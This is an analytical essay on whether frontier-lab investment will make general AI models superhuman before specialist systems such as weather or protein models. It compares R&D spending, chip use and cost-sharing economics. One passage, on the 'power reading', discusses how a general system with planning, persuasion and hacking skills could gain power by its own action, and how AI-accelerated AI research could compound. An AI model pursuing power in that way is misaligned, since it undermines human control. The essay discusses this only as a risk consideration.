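# Will economic incentives make general AI models superhuman before specialist systems?

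## Stating the question so that it can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fall roughly into two kinds. A general model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated kinds of work, such as writing software, explaining contracts and summarising medical papers. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are examples. A specialist system is one whose training data, design and purpose all belong to one field, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins. Systems of both kinds already outperform the best people at some tasks.

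Most private money for AI research goes to a few frontier labs, the companies that train general models at or near the highest current capability. This funding may lead general models to surpass human performance first, in one field after another. We can't check that prediction until we define "general", "superhuman" and "first", and "first" is the hardest to define.

### A general model and a weather model

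Google makes both general and specialist systems, so two of its products are convenient to compare. Gemini is the general model, and its current versions on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page include Gemini 4 Argon. WeatherNext 3, the specialist, is a forecasting model that Google released in September 2026.

Work on a general model starts with pretraining, in which developers gather a huge, deliberately mixed body of material and have the model predict parts of it, most often the next fragment of a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The model picks up some grammar and chemistry without being taught them directly, because they help it predict. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the material used for that earlier-generation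 model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computing work, and the chips that do it, are usually called compute.

Post-training comes next and teaches particular skills and behaviour. Developers show the model worked examples, reward the answers that human raters prefer and, where a computer can check the result (as in mathematics or programming), reward correct answers. This stage takes less compute than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. Developers can also use it to steer a general model towards one field, for instance by training it further on many radiological images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the improvement in general models since the start of 2025 has come from post-training and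 from extra compute at the time of use, and less from increases in model size.

Then the lab runs the finished model for customers, who type into a chat window or connect their own software to the model. Every use takes some compute, and more if the model works through long intermediate steps before it answers. But programmers, lawyers and biologists all use the same weights, and the lab does not retrain the model for each of them.

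WeatherNext 3 was trained on a much narrower range of data. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) says the model takes in hourly mosaics of live satellite images and conventional records of the atmosphere, and was also trained on weather station readings and satellite measurements of rain. Every hour it produces a global forecast, with temperature and moisture on a 5-kilometre grid and winds aloft on a 25-kilometre grid. It cannot draft a letter or find a bug in a program. Whoever pays for such a model has to justify the expense by the value of its weather forecasts alone or, as Google can, by the benefit of better weather data to its other products.

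One of those other products is the Gemini app, where WeatherNext 3 now supplies the weather information, so a good forecast there is not evidence that Gemini itself can forecast. When a general model calls on a specialist for part of the work, it is fair to credit the specialist with that part.

### What counts as superhuman

A system is superhuman if it outperforms the best human experts, or the best method they had without AI, on a stated task and by a stated measure. The definition includes methods because in some fields, such as weather forecasting, no expert works unaided. The alternative to an AI forecast is a physics simulation run on a supercomputer, so Google uses fixed measures of error to compare WeatherNext with the simulations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

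This is close to the strictest grade in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems by breadth and performance. Its performance grades run from "competent", the 50th percentile of skilled adults, through the 90th and 99th percentiles to "superhuman", which means outperforming every human. Among narrow systems, it gives the top grade to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, and to the chess program Stockfish.

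Many writers use "superhuman" more loosely, which can change whether a system qualifies. Ethan Mollick's essay *Superhuman?*, written in the time of GPT-4, also applies the word to systems that beat most humans, or most experts. The essay gives the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored at the 90th percentile of test-takers. A later analysis, which Mollick recounts, put it at the 69th percentile overall and only the 48th among people who passed. By that analysis, GPT-4 did about as well as the typical newly qualified lawyer, who is far below the best lawyers.

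The human side of the comparison also changes. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people perform better with better tools, and that in the extreme case they could match any AI by building it and then using it. For the very demanding standard of superintelligence, they therefore compare the machine with large groups of experts who have only the technology of 2010. The definition above handles the problem more simply with the words "without AI", but conventional methods also keep improving, so a claim to be superhuman needs a date.

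### Three readings of "first"

On the *task reading*, the question is which kind of system first becomes superhuman at one measured task. The record so far is mixed. Specialists were first in chess and in protein structure, while general models have the stronger claim in parts of mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats by today's frontier models includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Deciding which kind of system comes first overall requires averaging over tasks, and the answer will depend heavily on which tasks are included.

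On the *job reading*, the question is which kind of system will first be superhuman across a whole job, such as bringing a drug to market. That job includes choosing a biological target, finding a molecule that acts on it, testing the molecule in animals and then in people, and satisfying a regulator. A system may be excellent at finding molecules but unable to design a trial. Mollick makes the same distinction between an AI that beats the average expert at one demanding task and an AI that beats that expert at every task in the job, and only the second could replace anyone.

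The job reading tends to favour general models, because most jobs mix several kinds of work. But a team of people could also run the job using a specialist system for each hard step, and some steps take time whichever model is used, such as waiting for patients in a clinical trial. The sensible measure is therefore the output of the whole job, for example the time and money spent per approved drug. If a general model plans the work and uses a specialist system for the chemistry, the specialist is first on the chemistry task, but the general model may still be first on the job.

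The *power reading* concerns abilities that would give whoever has them power over others. AI research is the leading candidate. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI that speeds up AI research could yield better AI, or more copies of it, which would speed up the research again. They do not claim that this feedback must keep accelerating, since returns may diminish and physical limits may slow it. Even a modest version would make a lead in AI research worth more than a lead in weather forecasting. Hacking, persuasion and long-range planning are also abilities of this kind.

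People who worry about a single AI system gaining decisive power care about the order because of the power reading. A system that is superhuman at predicting protein structures and can do nothing else has few ways to gain power by its own action, because it cannot plan, persuade people or break into computers. A system with the same skill in biology that is also competent at planning, persuasion and software has many more, even if those other abilities are not superhuman. Morris and colleagues make a related point about the order in which a single system gains abilities, with the example of a model that acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. If specialists come first in most fields, a capable general system would also arrive in a world where other people already have superhuman tools, some of them useful for defence. Specialists can still be dangerous.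 A narrow system for finding software flaws, for example, could give its owner a great deal of power, but that is a different problem from an AI system that pursues power itself.

Different steps of the judgement need different readings of the question. The concentration of investment bears on all three readings. The task reading applies to what a shared training bill saves, when a specialist is worth funding and whether general spending produces skill in a given field, because these all depend on performance on particular tasks. Competition between the labs also bears on the power reading, since the abilities they most want for their own use, in software and AI research, are largely the ones that confer power. Weather prediction takes the task reading because its task and measure are unusually clear. Drug discovery needs both the task reading and the job reading, because a superhuman result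 at one step can leave the number of new drugs unchanged. Chip design takes the task reading, with some attention to the power reading, since better chips mean more compute for whoever trains the next model.

### A rule for borderline cases

Many systems fall between Gemini and WeatherNext, so the rule is to classify each one by the purpose of its main training and by how widely people can use it. A general model with extra training in one field is still a general model.

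European law draws a similar line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from a rough test: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to forecast weather or play chess falls outside the category even at ten times that compute, and so does one that can only transcribe speech, although it produces text. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model does not normally become the provider of a new one if the modification uses less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, and in 2025 it expected few modifications to reach it. Although the threshold was designed to assign legal duties rather than to separate general models from specialist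 ones, it is a reasonable signal for when to classify a modified model afresh.

Under this rule, Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical space, counts as general because Google DeepMind (2026) built it on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, also counts as general, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it specialised for mathematics. A radiology model built on Gemini would count as general even if its advantage came from one hospital's scans, because its developer relied on a pretraining run that other markets paid for, though this may seem generous to the general side. The cost of the extra training should be counted separately.

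The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and where small molecules bind. All of those tasks lie within molecular biology, so AlphaFold 3 is a specialist under the rule used here. Classing AlphaFold as general would allow someone to report that general AI came first in structural biology, even though no general model like Gemini was involved.

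Dividing AI systems into general and specialist is good enough for a question about money, because what matters is whether sales in unrelated markets help pay for a system's training, and usually they either do or don't. One could object that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, recounts that objection to the two-way split in Morris and colleagues' scheme, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use graded levels instead. Grades are surely better for describing what a system can do.

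### Three positions

One position is that economic incentives will make general models superhuman before specialist systems. A frontier lab can spread the cost of training a model across every market it sells to, so it can spend far more on training than any one field could support. Some of what the model learns for one market is also useful in the others.

Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson have each defended the opposite position, that economics keeps specialists first. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the technical case that a system that concentrates finite resources on one task should beat one that spreads them over many, and that training on unrelated tasks can make performance worse when the tasks compete for capacity inside the model. The paper grants that training on one task can help with another when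 they share a structure, and that a general model may recover some of the specialist's advantage by routing each query to a specialised part of itself.

The two positions disagree less about machine learning than it seems, because the argument from finite resources compares a generalist and a specialist on equal budgets, and the budgets are nowhere near equal. Suppose a frontier lab spends 1,000 times as much as all the specialists in some field together. If one dollar in 100 of the lab's spending helps in that field as much as a dollar spent there directly, the lab has in effect outspent the specialists ten to one. If the figure is one dollar in 10,000, the specialists have outspent the lab by the same margin. (The numbers are invented.)

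The remaining position is that general models will become superhuman first in some fields and specialist systems in others, because the specialists' budget and the usefulness of general training both vary. A model trained on most of the world's published mathematics has a good start on proving theorems, but it is much less clear what that training contributes to a forecast of tomorrow's rain.

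## Measuring how concentrated the investment is

Frontier labs outspend specialist developers in most fields, but the size of their lead depends on what you count. Writers on AI investment use at least five measures, often mixing them in one article, and the largest can be more than a hundred times the smallest.

### Five quantities

The easiest way to tell them apart is to trace a lab's money from when it is raised to when it is spent. The first stage is the capital raised, which is the usual headline figure. OpenAI, for example, raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to the news site TechSpot. The lab spends this capital over several years, along with what its customers pay.

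Much of the spending is rent for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, so they rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which pay for data-centre construction. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

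The lab uses some of its rented chips for research and development (R&D), and the R&D budget also covers researchers' pay. One part of R&D is the final training run, which produces the model the lab releases after a long series of experiments and abandoned attempts. The lab uses the other chips to run the finished model for customers, which is called inference.

These quantities can't be added together, because the same dollar can appear in OpenAI's funding round, its R&D expense and Microsoft's construction budget. They also can't be substituted for one another. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 would have cost about $70 billion to build. OpenAI's own compute bill for the year was only about $16 billion, partly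 because it had started the year with a third of that capacity.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

OpenAI's R&D expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to financial documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and TechSpot summarised. Revenue was lower in both years, at $3.7 billion and then $13.07 billion. The cost of revenue, probably mostly inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

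Research compute is only part of R&D expense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, uses Epoch AI's data to divide OpenAI's 2025 compute spending into $8.3 billion for R&D and $8 billion for inference. Salaries and share awards presumably account for much of the gap between that $8.3 billion and the $19.18 billion R&D expense. They can't account for all of it, because TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the R&D expense went to Microsoft, which is already more than $8.3 billion. The two sets of figures come from different leaks and may use different definitions. It seems safest to put OpenAI's 2025 research compute between $8 billion and $11 billion, or a little higher if it also paid other cloud companies for research.

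OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, research would receive about $25 billion.

Anthropic's figures are better documented because the company published a prospectus for its share offering in October 2026. For the first half of 2026, it reported revenue of $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports further expenses of $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. The company lost $693 million on its operations. Its much-quoted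 net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to spending because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

The $8.945 billion covers computing of every kind, so the research part has to be estimated. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, on revenue of $4.5 billion. This 60:40 split can't simply be applied to 2026. Inference cost Anthropic 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, and at that rate the revenue of early 2026 would have required $9.8 billion of inference, more than the entire compute line. Either Anthropic now spends far less on inference per dollar of revenue, or it records some of the cost elsewhere. Research compute of $3 billion to $6 billion for the half-year seems plausible,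 but that is a guess.

The totals have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter, more than in the previous six months combined.

### The final run is a small part of research

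Estimates of what it cost to train a famous model usually refer to the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked at how much this leaves out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' released models had cost to train and compared the two amounts. For most models they used this formula:

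cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 25% of that speed, it would take about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $22 million. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what share of peak speed the chips reach or what each hour costs, so Denain and Wu drew both values at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and reported the spread of results. They matched each period of spending to the models released a quarter later, since a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it.

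Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies despite their very different sizes, which is some reason to trust the general pattern.

The exact percentages are less reliable. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share drops to about 12%. The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading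 over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion.

Comparing a specialist's whole research budget with only a frontier lab's final training run therefore understates the lab's effort by a factor of perhaps four to ten. Other companies also benefit from the lab's exploration. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas worked and skip many of the experiments. The evidence for this is thin, because it covers only three companies, and although MiniMax's high share fits the account, Z.ai's share does not. Specialists also borrow from general research. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has also improved models in biology and robotics.

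### Who uses the chips

Chips give a second measure of concentration, one that does not depend on accounting rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's figure by converting the electrical capacity the company had disclosed into chips. For the Google and Meta labs, it had to guess how the parent companies divide their much larger fleets, and its range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

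Together the five labs used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. By then chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. Epoch AI reasonably concluded that the labs probably used less than half. Its count leaves out some of the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Including those chips could raise the labs' share by as much as five percentage points.

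Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the rest, but it names the likely users. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on sites like Instagram, are a large user. Outside estimates put them at about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini for companies and rents chips to outside customers. Other likely users are smaller language-model developers, people running models whose weights are public, and systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. Only this last group includes specialist scientific systems.

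A specialist with money could therefore still find chips at the end of 2025, but it now competes with the labs for them. Epoch AI suspects that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI caused a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026. In its simple projection, if the two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI does not expect the trend to continue that long without an enormous change in the economy.

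### Counting investment by field

The most detailed count published in 2026 is Stanford HAI's, which covers private investment in AI companies in 2025. The total was $344.7 billion, of which $143.2 billion went to a segment for AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Pharmaceutical AI companies received $10.6 billion, biotech $4.8 billion, medical and healthcare $11.8 billion and semiconductors $4.4 billion. The count has no segment for weather or for science in general.

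The segments only loosely match the division between general models and specialist systems. The largest segment includes companies that run data centres, and Stanford HAI warns against reading it as a measure of any one activity. The semiconductor segment fits even less well because it does not separate companies that make chips for AI from companies that use AI to design chips.

A newer count by the data company PitchBook uses broader categories. Investors put $255.5 billion into AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* (2026). "Horizontal platforms", which sell to many industries, received $197 billion of it. "Vertical applications", which serve one industry, received $22 billion, semiconductors $5 billion, and autonomous machines such as robots and driverless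 cars $29 billion.

OpenAI's $122 billion round, Anthropic's $30.6 billion round and xAI's $20 billion round account for most of the horizontal money. Excluding these rounds, the platforms raised about $24 billion, barely more than the vertical applications. So investors favour three particular companies more than they favour general AI. They will also invest heavily in a specialist when its market is large enough. Waymo, whose system only drives, raised $16 billion in the same quarter.

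The pattern continued beyond that quarter. PitchBook (2026) found that AI companies took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that US venture investors deployed in the first half of the year. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports a lower share for the third quarter, but that figure covers worldwide funding and comes from a different data company, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean AI's share fell.

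### One ratio, worked several ways

The segment count is most usable for biology. Pharmaceutical and biotech AI companies together received $15.4 billion in 2025. The general side, counted as models and infrastructure, received $143.2 billion, about nine times as much.

The $143.2 billion is capital raised, but the argument about which kind of system comes first is about research. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025 was $19.2 billion. Anthropic's was at most $7 billion, a figure that includes $4.1 billion of compute and treats all its spending on staff and other items as research. In the table, the biology figure stays the same and only the measure used for general AI changes.

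| General side, 2025 | Amount | Multiple of the $15.4 billion for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 9.3 |
| R&D expense of OpenAI and Anthropic | about $26 billion | 1.7 |
| R&D compute of OpenAI and Anthropic | $12.4 billion | 0.8 |
| Final training runs, at a tenth of R&D compute | $1.2 billion | 0.08 |

The general side leads by nine to one in the first row and trails by twelve to one in the last, so someone could use accurate figures to argue either case.

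The lower rows understate the labs' spending advantage because they compare one year of the labs' spending with money that biology companies will use over several years. Comparing annual research spending is fairer. If the biology companies take three years to spend what they raised, they spend about $5 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic outspend them five to one. Those two labs had just under half of the five labs' chips at the end of 2025. If the other three spent on research in proportion to their chips, the five together spent about $55 billion, or about eleven times as much as the biology companies. Both assumptions are rough, and this ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

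Even so, the ratio is far below a thousand to one. If it is near ten to one, the labs match the biology specialists only if a dollar of general research advances biology at least as much as ten cents of research aimed at it. Counting private investment the same way gives 33 to one for semiconductors. The ratio for AI that designs chips must be higher, because most of the $4.4 billion invested in semiconductors presumably went to making chips. In fields with very little private investment, the ratio could be in the hundreds or thousands.

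### Traps in the figures

A company may not have spent the capital it has raised. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still held $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading, because revenue from customers covered most of its costs. Funding rounds can also count the same money twice. PitchBook points out that investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in the second quarter of 2026.

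Using spending commitments to measure investment causes larger errors. According to the draft prospectus cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), Anthropic had committed to spend that sum on computing power over the next decade, most of it payable whether or not the company uses the capacity. A month later, Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither figure should be compared with a specialist developer's annual budget, because the commitments are spread over several years. For example, one equipment lease in the prospectus comes to $125.2 billion over five years, according to Franzen, or about $25 billion a year. Signing a lease also doesn't determine whether the chips will be used for research or for serving customers.

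The same uncertainty affects every total for compute. Describing OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill for 2025 as the cost of training its models overstates its research spending by roughly a factor of two. The $50 billion budget for 2026 could be misread in the same way, with a larger error.

Start-up counts both overstate and understate investment in specialist systems. PitchBook's *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025) observes that many vertical applications are built on general models, so counting them as specialist systems inflates the total. A legal assistant that runs on GPT, for example, adds to the vertical total and also to OpenAI's revenue. The counts also miss much specialist work that large companies fund from their own budgets. Stanford HAI's figures cover only private funding rounds, so they leave out internal research at Nvidia and drug companies, as well as WeatherNext and AlphaFold.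 Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind may include the chips behind those two systems, which would count specialist work as general. Public spending, including the budgets of national weather services, is also missing.

These omissions matter most in weather prediction, drug discovery and chip design, where Alphabet and Nvidia do some of the leading work. Investment segments are too broad to show investment in those fields, so the funding of particular teams is better evidence. These teams include independent companies, such as WindBorne in weather and Ricursive in chip design, and Alphabet's own drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

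## Working out what a shared training cost saves

The main economic argument for general models is that customers in many fields can share the cost of training one model. A few quantities determine whether this costs less than training a specialist model for each field.

The argument combines two kinds of saving. Economies of scale lower the average cost of a product as the producer makes more of it. If a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run, the average answer costs $1.01 when the developer sells a billion of them and two cents when it sells 100 billion. Economies of scope let one producer serve several markets for less than separate producers would spend. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of a language model that can plan a holiday and find errors in code.

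Economies of scale alone don't favour general models over specialist ones. A weather model also costs a lot to train and little to run, so its cost per user also falls as it gains users. The case for general models depends on economies of scope, which are the savings from sharing one training cost across many kinds of task.

### The cost test

Suppose that training a general model costs F, adapting it to one field costs a, and training a specialist for one field costs s. Adaptation covers the field's data, further training, tools and approvals. For n fields, one general model is cheaper than n specialists when

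F + na < ns

If F = 10, a = 0.5 and s = 2, in any unit of money, then with ten fields the general model costs 15 and the specialists cost 20. With five fields, the general model costs 12.5 and the specialists cost 10. The general model becomes cheaper at seven fields, where it costs 13.5 and the specialists cost 14. In general, it is cheaper when the number of fields exceeds F ÷ (s − a), and it is never cheaper if a is at least as large as s. With s kept at 2, the smallest number of fields at which the general model is cheaper varies as follows.

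| Adaptation cost a | F = 5 | F = 10 | F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| 1.9 | 51 | 101 | 201 |
| 2 | never | never | never |

Doubling the shared training cost, F, roughly doubles the number of fields needed. Doubling the adaptation cost, a, has a smaller effect while a is low, but doubling it from 1 to 2 rules out the general model. The adaptation cost also matters more as the number of fields grows, because the general model's cost per field is F ÷ n + a. With 100 fields and the original numbers, the cost per field is 0.6, which rises to 0.7 if F doubles and to 1.1 if a doubles. The two effects are equal at 20 fields. Frontier labs sell to many more kinds of customer than that, so for them an error in a matters more than the same percentage error in F.

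F matters even less when we consider a single field. Once customers in other fields have paid for the training, the lab only needs a further field to cover the cost of its own adaptation. If customers in that field would pay 1 in total, they cannot support a specialist that costs 2, but they can support an adaptation that costs 0.5. Anything they pay above 0.5 goes toward F, though this may be very little.

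Real fields have different costs, so a general model can pass the test overall and still be the wrong choice in some fields. Suppose nine fields have the costs above, but the adaptation cost a is 3 in a tenth. The nine fields together save 13.5, which more than covers F. The tenth should still have its own specialist, because adapting the general model to it would cost 1 more than training a specialist.

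The test is only fair if a and s are the costs of reaching the same level of performance, which here is superhuman. Adaptation may get much more expensive near that level. A lab might spend little to make its model as good as a competent radiologist and a great deal to make it better than the best radiologists. The cheaper route also won't necessarily get there first, since a government or a rich company may pay for the more expensive one and finish sooner.

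### Why Korinek and Vipra expected concentration

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide costs in nearly the same way for foundation models, their term for large models that people can adapt to many uses. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, which corresponds to F. Fine-tuning, or further training on data from one area, adds a smaller fixed cost for each area, which corresponds to a. Each use then adds a variable cost, which they describe as low.

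They trace the size of F to compute, data and talent. Compute is the largest of the three. They cite estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost of a final run to nearly $4 billion. Labs had already used much of the good public text, and 79% of US news sites were blocking the crawlers OpenAI uses to collect web pages, which gives an advantage to companies with large private collections of data. Talent is scarce because learning to build frontier models takes years. The people who can do it prefer employers with a lot of compute, so a new lab has to pay extra to lure them away.

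As F rises, a market of a given size can support fewer producers. If customers will pay 60 in total towards training, they can support six labs when F is 10 but only two when F is 30. Korinek and Vipra noted that the market was also growing, and left open whether it or F would grow faster. They also expected leading labs to benefit from data on user behaviour, users' reluctance to switch, and using their own models to develop better ones.

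Their forecast became more cautious as the market changed. In 2023 they thought the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply the whole market most cheaply. By November 2024, 16 labs had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4, so they described competition as fierce and treated market concentration as a future risk.

Newer figures partly support the forecast. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that companies are spending $177 billion a year on using AI. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of this spending, up from 50% a year earlier. But the split among the three has changed a lot. Anthropic's share of what companies pay to connect their own software to language models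 rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

This does not show that general models beat specialists. High training costs explain why there are few frontier labs, but a hospital group deciding whether to train its own radiology model faces a different choice. Having several labs also weakens the cost argument somewhat. Vipra and Korinek observe that a single producer would be the most efficient, because several labs training similar models duplicate the expense. In the example above, if three labs each spend 10 and customers must cover it all, the general models need 21 fields instead of seven. Competition between the labs has other effects that may outweigh this one.

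### How each new use pays for a better core

The cost test treats F as a single payment, but labs keep training new models. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995) explains why this kind of investment can sustain itself. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use, that has great potential for improvement, and that makes research in those sectors more productive. Its examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor.

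The argument is that a better core technology makes more applications worth developing, and each new application brings customers who would benefit from a still better core, which makes further improvement more profitable. Suppose an improvement costs 3 and is worth 0.4 to each field that uses the technology. If five fields use it, the improvement is worth only 2 in total and nobody should make it, but if ten do, it is worth 4. A specialist developer serving one field would gain only 0.4, so it would never make the improvement.

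Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected too little innovation, too late, when the core's producer and the companies that build applications on it deal only at arm's length. A company that develops an application ignores the benefit to other sectors when the core improves as a result, and the core's producer can't collect the full value of its improvements. Frontier labs have partly avoided this problem by selling their own applications, which lets them keep more of the gain from a better model.

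The loop also depends on improvements that help many fields at once, as a more reliable electric motor helped everyone who used motors. If a lab makes its model better at one programming language and nothing else, the improvement gives a chemist no reason to become a customer. How widely real improvements in AI help across fields is an open question, and coding is the best place to look because so much of the money comes from it.

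### Coding as a source of finance

Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend $34 billion a year on AI for coding, 44% of the $77.3 billion they spend on AI applications. Rojas reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex account for $24 billion of that, up from about $1 billion the year before. Both products are agents, meaning the model plans and carries out a series of steps (here writing, running and correcting code) with little supervision.

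Comparing these figures with the labs' run rates, which are recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, gives an estimate of coding's share of lab revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August 2026. The two coding products would be 23% of that. The share at Anthropic alone was similar. Claude Code was earning more than $14 billion a year by June and then grew slowly, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic's total run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

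Coding's real share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is probably higher. Independent coding companies such as Cursor collect another $10.1 billion from customers and pay some of it to the labs whose models they use. If the entire $34 billion reached Anthropic and OpenAI, coding would bring in 32% of their revenue. Many programmers also use the models through general subscriptions or their own software, and these counts may miss that revenue. A quarter to a third seems a reasonable estimate, though the true share is more likely to be above that range than below it.

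A lab can spend revenue on research only after paying to serve its customers. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analysis written before the company published its accounts, suggested that Anthropic might keep 15% to 25% of what its heaviest business customers pay and more than 60% of what light subscribers pay. Programmers who leave agents running all day are probably closer to the first group. At 15%, the $24 billion from the two coding products would leave $3.6 billion a year, and at 60% it would leave $14.4 billion. Even the lower figure is about 70% of the roughly $5 billion a year that specialist AI companies in pharmaceuticals and biotech have to spend from the funding they raised in 2025.

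The lab spends that surplus on its next model, which then serves every customer, including those who contributed almost nothing. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports two facts from Anthropic's prospectus that show how uneven the contributions are. The first is that business users who don't write code pay less than $75 a month on average. Covering Anthropic's research compute for 2025 would have taken more than 4.5 million of them, even if serving them had cost nothing. The second is that NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write navigation commands for the Perseverance rover, which led to the first AI-planned drive on Mars. Nobody would have trained a frontier model just to drive rovers, but NASA could use one because software companies had already paid for it.

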